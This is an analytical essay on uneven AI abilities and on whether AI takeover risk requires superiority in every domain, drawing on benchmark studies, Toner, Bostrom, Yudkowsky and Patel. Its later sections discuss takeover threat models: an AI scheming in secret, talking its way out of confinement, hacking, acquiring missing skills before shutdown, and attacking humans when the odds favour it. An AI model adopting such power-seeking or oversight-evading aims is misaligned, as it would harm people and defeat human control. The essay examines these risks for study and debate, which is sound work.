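Moravec's observation still holds for robots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review published in July 2026, cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's definitions cover only cognitive abilities, so poor dexterity alone wouldn't disqualify a system. But a robot that can't tidy a kitchen may also have cognitive problems, such as trouble recognising a half-hidden cup or planning a route around a chair.

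AI has improved quickly at long tasks. The same review describes a comparison from Stanford's 2025 index in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. In a simulated software company in 2024, the best agents completed about 30% of their tasks without help. These results are now out of date, because current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

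Ethan Mollick, a management professor who worked on the consultant experiment, thinks the newest models come close to AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, though it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. His definition leaves out dealing with other people and with the physical world, as well as most whole jobs, since using a computer is usually only one part of them.

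### Profiles of separate abilities

Tests of single tasks can't show the overall shape of a model's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* comes closer by giving up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities, with full marks for matching a well-educated adult:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
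| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's zero for storing memories bears on whether AI can learn on the job. An employee with the same problem would arrive each morning having forgotten everything she had learned since she was hired. Users can partly compensate by giving the model a lot of text to read each time, such as all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions", and say this one is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. GPT-5 is more than a year old, though, so its score describes AI in 2025.

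A total score can hide such a gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories still earns nine points from the two abilities, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, saying that a model with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

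These profiles are of limited use for recognising a superintelligence, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, and so would a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and a sample of people, then comparing their scores in each of ten faculties. One system might fall below the median person in some faculties, another might beat the median in all ten, and a third might reach the 99th percentile in all ten. The third would be the closest to a superintelligence, but it could still fall short, because one person in a hundred reasons at the 99th percentile and very few of those people could compete with the best mathematicians at mathematics or the best lawyers at law. The paper's example profiles are of hypothetical systems, so they don't show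 how real ones would score.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Other researchers have found considerable generality in AI. They compare many models on *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI, and look for a general factor like the one psychologists find in people.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that language models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found the same pattern in scores collected by Artificial Analysis.

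| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 versions | 12 | 79% |

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. One reason for the higher figures for AI models is that newer models tend to be better at everything, just as shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracted the estimated rise in scores over time, the share explained by one component fell from 90% to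 77%, which still leaves a strong general factor.

The benchmarks may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A school that tested its pupils only on algebra, geometry and trigonometry would find a strong general factor too, but it would learn little about their ability in other subjects, such as French.

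Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a more varied collection of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and the main component explains only about half of the variation in scores. Even so, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between models' rankings on benchmarks from different categories, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

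Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three factors, including comprehension and reasoning. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors among 60 models. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

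Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Some other prediction methods did better with the average than with the three factors.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that models are starting to specialise. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, one component explained 64% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, down from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and when models from all periods were pooled, the share on the same benchmarks stayed above 90%.

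The paper's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After removing the general component from scores on five benchmarks, it found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders, which seems to show that being better at one kind of task makes models worse at another. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so the remainders are roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. For each model, these differences must add up to about zero. If five quantities vary equally and always add up to zero, their average correlation is −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete.

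### How both findings can be true

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. Suppose that four models and one person take three tests:

| | Science questions | Coding | Line puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Model B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 15 |
| Model D | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Person | 40 | 30 | 95 |

A single factor explains all of the variation among the models, so a model's other two scores can be worked out exactly from its science score. Yet every model does far worse on line puzzles than on science, and model D scores 50 points higher than the person on two tests and 75 points lower on the third.

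The statistics don't show this because researchers usually rescale each benchmark before they look for factors, as Zhu did, so that its average is zero and its standard deviation is one. Model A then scores −1.34 on all three tests, B scores −0.45, C scores 0.45 and D scores 1.34. The three columns are now identical, so they no longer show that all the models are bad at line puzzles.

Factor analysis explains variation in scores, so it leaves out any test on which every model scores zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. A factor analysis of models like these would therefore omit the ability in which they differed most from people.

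We also can't use the factor to place a person on the scale. The science and coding scores of the person in the table put her halfway between A and B, which predicts a score of 7.5 on the line puzzles. But she scores 95, which would put her 15 steps above D.

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a talk called *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* in October 2025. She said that a year earlier the best models were answering about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A young child can count the crossings but could not answer the science questions.

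A general factor gives some reason to expect weak abilities to improve along with strong ones, but they may improve slowly. If each new model in the example gains five points on line puzzles, the 15th model after D will be the first to match the person. By then, the models' lead in science and coding would be very large, though measuring it would require sufficiently hard tests.

### Whether the gaps are closing

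Many specific gaps between AI and human performance have closed quickly. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that people can usually solve without special training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

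When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so some of what looked like a missing ability was probably a poor fit between the model and the standard setup.

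The evidence is mixed on whether AI's abilities have become more even overall. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the standard deviation of the ten ability scores rose from about 2.7 points to 3.1, which suggests that abilities became slightly less even. But the average score more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell by almost half relative to the average. The number of abilities with a score of zero also fell, from four to one.

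Whether a machine is a superintelligence depends mainly on how many domains remain in which people do better or the machine's lead is too small. Neither kind of spread matters much. A model that was ten times better than people at mathematics and twice as good at everything else would be very uneven, but people would have no advantage left.

### Temporary gaps or a steady supply of new ones

Toner describes two common reasons for expecting the unevenness to disappear. Some people expect AI systems that can do everything a remote worker does, so that employers can use them without reorganising anything. Others expect AI to take over AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner says they may be right.

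A third reason is that one weakness can hold back many abilities at once. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that stops a whole system from advancing. Long-term memory might be an example. A model that could remember what happened last month might quickly become better at teaching, managing projects and looking after patients, which all depend on knowing the same people over time.

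Toner herself gives four reasons why unevenness might last:

- **Some work is hard to check.** Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics or programming problems because a computer can tell whether an answer is right. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good.
- **Some knowledge is hard to write down.** A model can read all of a company's code. It can't as easily learn what a university finance officer knows about which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
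- **Some settings contain opponents.** Nobody tries to trick a scientist's research assistant, but customers, hackers and enemy armies may try to trick other systems, much as a strong amateur tricked the Go program KataGo.
- **Some thinking depends on physical experience.** Toner's husband is a chemist, and she doubts that an AI which had never built or repaired equipment could advise him as well as a scientist with decades in the laboratory.

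Toner does not say that any of these obstacles is permanent. She thinks AI's abilities could remain uneven even if it eventually becomes better than people at most or all things, and she is mainly interested in the order in which it gains those abilities. Her argument therefore does not show that superintelligence is impossible.

There may also be a deeper problem with how models learn. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's (2026) essay in The Yale Review, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". It gives an example from research at Apple in 2025. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. All the models tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. The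 result is old by the standards of AI, but it illustrates how a skill that looks complete can depend on the form of the question.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies one possible cause in a small artificial task. A neural network had to predict a property of the next board of numbers, which required adding up some of the numbers on the current board and keeping track of a setting carried over from earlier boards. The network learned to do the sums unevenly, and this explained part of its uneven performance at prediction. If large models work similarly, a gap in one basic skill could cause failures in many seemingly unrelated tasks, and fixing that skill might repair several of them together.

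Developers can often close a gap by training for it. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a limited budget that a developer divides among abilities. In this model, more training towards a narrow goal doesn't necessarily make abilities more even, but adding goals that target neglected abilities can revive them. Gaps would then last mainly where developers lack a good way to train for an ability or enough reason to pay for it. This fits Toner's remarks about work that is hard to check.

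That researchers keep finding new gaps in AI's abilities is weak evidence that AI is staying uneven, because they look for such gaps and could keep finding them even as fewer remain. Once models have solved one benchmark, people design another that models fail, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them.

### Evidence that would distinguish them

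Epoch AI's distinction between "deep" and "contingent" worlds helps frame the disagreement. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Scores would rise together in both worlds, so the general factor isn't evidence for one over the other.

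Epoch AI sees slight evidence, in the second, weaker component of its data, that models' abilities depend on what developers choose to train them for. Claude models released between June 2024 and May 2025 were unusually good at working as agents and less good at advanced mathematics, which matches what people believed about Anthropic's priorities. A better test would be to give models an unusual task that no developer has trained them for, and see whether the models with the highest general scores do best. Outsiders would find this test difficult to run because they don't know what the training data contain.

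Two lists of tasks would help further. Suppose researchers drew 200 tasks at random from the work people did in 2026, recorded how well skilled people did them, and tested every new model on the same list. Each year they would also draw 200 fresh tasks, keep them secret until the test, and again compare the models with people. The results might follow one of these patterns:

| Tasks on which people still do better | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
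|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, in every case | 80 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| Fresh lists, if gaps are temporary | 80 | 42 | 17 | 3 |
| Fresh lists, if new gaps keep appearing | 80 | 70 | 65 | 62 |

The fresh lists are needed to distinguish the two views, because developers could reach the same result on the original list by training for each task on it. The researchers would have to choose the fresh tasks at random instead of picking ones that models fail.

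Sorting AI systems' remaining failures by type would test Toner's explanation. If she is right, a growing share should involve work that is hard to check, unwritten knowledge, opponents or physical experience. If models caught up with people at business strategy as quickly as at programming, the difficulty of checking answers could not have been holding them back.

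## Whether the danger depends on superiority in every respect

If AI's abilities stay uneven, there may never be a machine that is better than people at everything. That would remove the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe only if the danger depends on superiority in every respect.

### Where the argument uses breadth

Their argument that AI could take control from humanity runs roughly as follows:

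1. People will build AI that is far better than humans in virtually all domains.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Power over people and resources helps with almost any goal, so these systems will try to gain it.
4. People will have no advantage with which to stop them.
5. The systems will foresee whatever countermeasures people try.
6. So AI will take control from humanity.

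A mind can have a goal, and see that money would help with it, without being good at everything. Breadth matters more to the claim that people couldn't stop the AI. If a machine is far better than people at every relevant task, including foreseeing an opponent's moves, they have no skill they can use to beat it. Bostrom relies on this when he says that a superintelligence would not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans could foresee its failure. The Go program KataGo repeatedly fell into a trap that amateurs could see, which is a reason not to assume the same of a system with narrower abilities.

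Defining superintelligence as better than humans in every respect makes it easier to argue that people could not stop it, but harder to argue that anyone will build it. MIRI argues that once AI can do the full range of tasks that the smartest humans can, it will drastically outperform them because it will still be faster. That seems right, but it assumes that AI has already caught up with humans at the tasks where it was behind.

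*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who allows for AI that is superhuman at some tasks and not at others. The chance that such an AI could take control depends on which tasks they are. To avoid this complication, the post assumes superhuman performance at all important tasks, and admits that this is "not an innocuous assumption".

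Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AI that is superior at everything, and a 90% chance that such an AI would take control. That contributes 18 percentage points to the total risk. If they also think there is a 50% chance of AI with superhuman but uneven abilities, and a 30% chance that it would take control, that adds another 15 points. Someone who considered only AI that is superior at everything would miss almost half of the total risk.

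Several versions of the argument that AI is dangerous don't require it to surpass humans at everything. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes systems that are more capable than humans in many domains, outnumber them, and already run parts of the economy and armed forces. Systems with different strengths might also cooperate to seize power. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists superiority across all cognitive domains as one of several properties that might make an AI decisive in world events. Others include understanding people well enough to manipulate them and devising strategies that people did not foresee. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions particular skills, such as designing technology and scheming.

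### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his 2014 book, Bostrom also gives a version without dominance. He lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for control, and calls great superiority at any of them a *superpower*:

| Superpower | Skills | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals, overcome intelligent opponents |
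| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Win supporters, talk its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Steal money and computing power, take over infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technology | Build weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | Buy influence, services and hardware |

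Bostrom's list of superpowers leaves out most of what people do, including cooking, painting and comforting one another. But an AI has a superpower in a listed task only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI twice as good as the best human hacker would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams could together still keep it out.

Bostrom thinks a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but leaves open whether a system could have some of them for long without acquiring the rest. He imagines an engineering AI that is brilliant at designing molecules and has no other skills, but doubts that this would be enough, since the AI might also have to interpret requests, anticipate how its designs would behave in the real world and obtain materials.

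In a takeover scenario that Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, an AI designs proteins that assemble into microscopic machines, orders them from laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. Bostrom points out that only the design work requires superhuman ability. Many people can deceive a stranger online, and a human devised the plan.

In Bostrom's more general scenario, however, the AI is a full superintelligence by the time it acts. It starts out good mainly at AI research, improves itself until it has all the other superpowers, and only then prepares in secret to take control. This scenario therefore depends on whether an AI with one great strength could acquire the others.

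### From one skill to the rest

An AI that lacks a skill may still have it within what Bostrom calls its indirect reach, because it can develop the skill later. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to his book, gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and uses that ability to build its own social skills. An AI that is brilliant at strategy might instead arrange to be the system that human programmers choose to improve.

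Even a fairly weak mind can have enormous indirect reach. Bostrom defines a capability threshold above which a patient, careful and united civilization without intelligent opponents could eventually settle much of the accessible universe. He thinks humanity passed it long ago, perhaps when people had only stone axes, bone tools and fire.

That example also shows that indirect reach is a poor guide to who would win a contest. The hunters of 20,000 years ago had descendants who built rockets, but this would not have helped the hunters against a modern army arriving the following week. Bostrom accepts that an agent's power depends on how its abilities compare with those of its rivals. Several things could stop an AI from acquiring a missing skill before its rivals act.

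An AI that lacks a skill its plan requires can still be dangerous if it has time to acquire it. Suppose an AI is only a fifth as good at persuasion as its plan requires, and its research doubles its skill every six months. It needs log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months. If people discover the plan and shut the AI down after a year, it fails. If its skill doubles every three months instead, it needs only about seven months and succeeds before the shutdown.

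Extra copies of the AI may not speed up the research much. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* used lists of important discoveries to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Another reader thinks earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. AI copies that share memories might be able to keep up with one another's work, but the remaining discoveries would still be hard.

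*The bullseye framework*, a sceptical essay by a computational physicist, disputes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a few webcam images of a falling apple. The images don't contain the data to show that masses attract each other, because a webcam can't detect the apple's pull on anything else. The essay also doubts that any amount of intelligence would let an AI guess a stranger's password on the first try from a chat log.

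Some calculations are too large for any computer. Describing N electrons exactly enough to predict their behaviour might take a grid with 100 points in each of 3N directions, which means storing 10^(6N) numbers. A nitrogen molecule has 14 electrons, so it would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations and test the results in a laboratory.

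The physicist therefore expects any plan for taking over the world to need trial and error, which takes time and might attract attention. This is a good objection to a plan that has to work the first time. It is weaker against an AI that already helps run laboratories, because its experiments might look like ordinary research.

The same essay argues that an AI might be unable to correct itself. In its example, an AI that is almost 100% certain that the Earth is flat invents ever more elaborate conspiracy theories instead of learning the truth. Suppose, though, that the AI gave a round Earth one chance in a billion, and each independent observation was twice as likely on a round Earth as on a flat one. After 30 observations the odds would be about even, and after 40 they would be about a thousand to one in favour of a round Earth. The example therefore works only if the AI is completely certain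 or weighs evidence badly. Weighing evidence badly is the more serious obstacle, because the AI would use the same reasoning to check itself.

People, or other AI systems working for them, could cut off an AI's computing power. The physicist adds that a more powerful rival with different goals may overtake an AI that waits too long. The argument from indirect reach is therefore most convincing for an AI that learns quickly and can keep learning unnoticed.

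### How much superiority would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could be deadly without being a full superintelligence. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. The takeover story in their book begins with AI that is only slightly smarter than people. They assume that such an AI would beat the most competent humans at a wide range of difficult tasks, though top humans might still do better at a few.

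Joshua Fox had already made a similar point in *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*. As a convenient shortcut, he used to define the feared system as an AI that far outdoes humans in all areas. He says such superiority would be enough for great harm or benefit but isn't necessary. An AI that surpassed people at everything except fine cooking could still conquer the Earth, and another could turn the solar system into paperclips without understanding why the comedian Benny Hill is funny.

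Fox thinks the danger depends on whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. An airport train can take a passenger to the wrong terminal against his will, and a virus can spread even though people want to stop it, but neither outwits anyone. If engineers built a greatly superhuman AI that could never change, he thinks it would be just as much of a concern as one that could improve itself.

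Fox makes his case easier by choosing exceptions that wouldn't make an AI less dangerous. An AI that surpassed people at everything except lying would have much more trouble keeping a plot secret. His argument shows that some weaknesses don't matter, but not that any particular real system's weaknesses are among them.

How much ability AI would need to be dangerous also depends on what people stand to lose. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilization. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require AI to have extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

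### Weaknesses people could use

The physicist's essay makes one of the better cases that uneven abilities would protect people. Developers remove the flaws that affect an AI's intended work, but may leave others alone. The world chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, but they did not make him worse at chess. Since developers don't set out to train AI to conquer the world, the physicist expects it to be especially flawed at that.

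A commenter answers that developers do train AI in many of the skills it would need to take over the world: planning, influencing people, controlling machines, cybersecurity, inventing technology, engineering, running large organisations and communicating with people and other AIs. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking over the world than playing chess does. This is a strong reply, because companies would pay a great deal for an AI with these skills.

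Another commenter thinks that an AI would have to be close to the best in all eight areas and that this is extremely unlikely. If skills in these areas were independent, only one person in 10^24 would be in the top 0.1% in all of them. The skills are correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but the commenter still considers it astronomically low.

When pressed further, the commenter agrees that even an unspecialised AI might overtake the best human specialists. The commenter still objects that the AI would also have to beat other AI systems, some of them specialists working for people. Those systems are a more serious obstacle, but they protect people only if people still control them.

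The probability that an AI can take control depends heavily on whether it needs all eight skills or only one. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being good enough at each, independently. If it needs them all, the probability that it can take control is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If any one is enough, the probability is 99.6%. The real requirement is surely somewhere in between, since a great hacker with no sense of strategy might be caught, but a great strategist who can't hack might hire someone who can.

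AI also depends on people for abilities it lacks. The physicist notes that humans control the world's resources and can live and fight without computers or electricity. They can also inspect an AI during development and delete it at any time. An AI that can't repair power stations may therefore have good reason not to harm the people who repair them.

Tools and hired workers could fill some of these gaps. Bostrom thinks one willing accomplice might provide enough physical help to begin with. Toner expects combinations of people and AI to remain useful for a long time because people can make up for the AI's weaknesses. She counts this as good news for plans to use some AI systems to monitor and restrain others. But such combinations could also help an AI or a person seeking power. Human help is unreliable, though, since a helper who discovers the plan can go to the police.

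Like Goldfeder and colleagues, the physicist expects specialists to outperform generalists. He thinks future AI may therefore consist of many specialised programs under a manager that people could replace if it rebelled. Replacing the manager would help little if the specialists cooperated against people. Bales says they are more likely to do this if they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with humans.

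### Failing visibly

An AI that wants to take over but can't may try and fail, and people would learn from the attempt. The physicist calls this a *warning shot*. People might respond by watching AI more closely, spending more on safety or banning the designs that led to the rebellion, which would make the next attempt harder. Suppose one AI in a billion could succeed, and one in ten thousand of the others rebelled openly. By the time people had built a billion AIs, they would have seen about 100,000 failed rebellions.

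These numbers are based on the assumption that an AI's chance of rebelling doesn't depend on its chance of success. But an AI that is good at strategy would know when it was too weak to win, and would wait. Failed rebellions would come mainly from AIs that misjudge their chances or fear that a stronger rival will soon overtake them. So whether an AI's uneven abilities lead to a warning depends on whether it lacks good judgement.

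A commenter on the essay objects that if one AI fails to take over, people will build a more capable one. The physicist replies that failed attempts would serve as warnings, and that if humanity's defences then improve faster than AI does, even a far more capable AI may never be able to win. The outcome therefore depends on how people respond as well as on which abilities AI has.

An average score could also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a government plans to restrict any AI that averages at least 80 across ten abilities. A system that scores 100 on hacking and persuasion and 40 on everything else would average only 52. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. For example, a model that is very good at biology could help an expert with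 bad intentions make a weapon. The article does say that losing control of AI altogether requires AGI, but even AGI falls well short of superintelligence.

### Intelligence and power

Greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

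Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, not because of exceptional skill at scheming. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

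A discussion on *Superintelligence 8* shows how institutions might stop a narrow superpower. One reader worries about an AI so good at trading shares that it acquires a large part of the world's wealth. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper, rather than let that happen. An AI's wealth depends on other people continuing to recognise its ownership.

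Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They use "intelligence" for everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, and they point out that this includes charisma as well as engineering skill, since both come from the brain. This answers the objection that physicists do not run the world, but it does not fully answer Patel, because a president's identical twin with exactly the same brain would still not command the army.

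Being better than humans in every respect is not enough to give a machine control. Such a machine would have no power if it were sealed in a room and nobody spoke to it or used its work.

Patel's argument also suggests that AI might gain power without being superior in every respect. He does not deny that AI could seek power, and he expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business. Toner thinks people in powerful positions may rely more and more on AI for advice. AI systems will not have to outwit anyone to gain control of companies, weapons and government offices if people give them that control.

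A reader of Patel's essay adds that a single AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. Thousands of nearly identical copies might then cooperate more closely than any human organisation. This would help them build their own institutions, though they would need others to trust or obey them until they could manage without people.

### Comparative advantage

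Some people hope that even an AI that is better than humans at everything would find it worthwhile to trade with them. The theory of *comparative advantage* says that both sides can gain from trade as long as they differ in what they have to give up to make each product. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the following example:

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video | Hamburgers given up per video |
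|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is far better at making both hamburgers and videos. But the person gives up only one hamburger to make a video, while the AI gives up four, so both gain if they trade a video for between one and four hamburgers. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules to get them instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

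The AI would gain much more by taking the person's energy than by trading with her. It could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she spends on one. Suppose she makes 100 videos a day, and the AI must either trade with her for the day or try to seize her energy. Trading saves it 10 joules per video, or 1,000 joules. Seizing her energy would give it 1,000,000 joules, so if a failed attempt loses it only the day's trade, it does better to attack whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

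The post says that the AI would attack even with one chance in fifty thousand of winning, but that leaves out the trade it would lose. An AI confident of winning would attack even after counting that loss. Trade makes peace more attractive, but it does little to protect people whose resources are worth far more to the other side than their work. The post adds that countries seldom gain so much by invading one another, because much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which war damages.

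Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up less than one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for the light that falls on Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would not necessarily pay. People could offer the AI something in return, but this would work only if the AI could not get it on better terms elsewhere or make more of it with the same sunlight.

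Yudkowsky grants that an AI that cared about people could spare them while giving up very little. He argues only that the sacrifice being small does not give an indifferent AI a reason to make it.

Even if AI never took anything by force, comparative advantage would not guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle explains who should do which work to produce the most, but not what anyone will earn. If an AI can make a video for one cent, nobody has to pay a person more than that. Someone who makes 100 videos a day would then earn at most a dollar a day. Even if no other work paid her better, she might be unable to buy enough food. When cars and tractors replaced horses, Europe's horse population fell by about 90%.

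*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a critical reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes him as saying that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at every conceivable task. That could happen if computing power stays scarce. Suppose an AI needs six minutes of computing to draw a portrait, and the same computing power could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines. Each portrait then costs $100 in lost earnings, so a human artist can charge almost that much. If more computers lower those earnings to $1 an hour, the portrait costs only ten cents, and the artist has to charge less than that to compete.

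*AGI will not make labor worthless* predicts that people who own AI will spend some of their profits on things humans make, and argues that workers can adapt in ways horses could not. It concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed. If wages fell short, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but only if people still controlled the governments.

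## Alternative definitions and what each would count

An AI that could take control from people might still lose to them at some tasks. Bostrom's definition might not count it as a superintelligence, but some newer definitions would. The differences are easiest to see by applying each definition to the same four systems:

- Stockfish, the chess engine
- the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra
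- a team of about 10,000 AI agents that solved a famous problem about fluids in September 2026
- an imaginary system that is far better than people at every kind of thinking but has no physical skill

### Superhuman and overwhelming AI

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares define *superhuman AI* as AI that has whatever separates humans from chimpanzees and is "clearly overall better than the smartest individual humans" at solving problems and working out what is true. Top humans may still do better than such an AI at a few tasks, whereas under their definition of superintelligence, no human would do better in any practically important domain.

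"Overall" seems to require weighting the tasks, but "clearly" limits the definition to AIs that come out ahead on every sensible weighting.

In mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares thought ChatGPT was "generally dumber in some deep sense" than a human. The models of late 2026 are harder to compare with humans. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Mollick finds that Fable 5.2 still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. The result of a fair comparison might depend on which tasks the examiners picked, so the models are not yet *clearly* better overall.

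Some people who expect AI to cause human extinction use a stronger term, *overwhelming superintelligence*. It means an AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could resist it only by becoming vastly more intelligent themselves or by using other very capable AI. The name is deliberately clumsy so that companies are unlikely to want it for their products.

One objection to this term is that whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence. A moderately clever AI might overwhelm a country that had let it run the army, while a much cleverer one might fail against a country that had prepared. Another objection is that the term doesn't distinguish AIs that people can't control from AIs that could build such an AI within months if they had enough computing power. People might be able to control the second kind by denying it that computing power.

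### Definitions by effect

*Takeover-capable AI* is AI that could take control from humanity, however intelligent it is. The term describes what people fear without implying that an AI would need a wholly different kind of intelligence to take over. Human conquerors have seized large parts of the world even though they were cleverer than their rivals only in limited ways.

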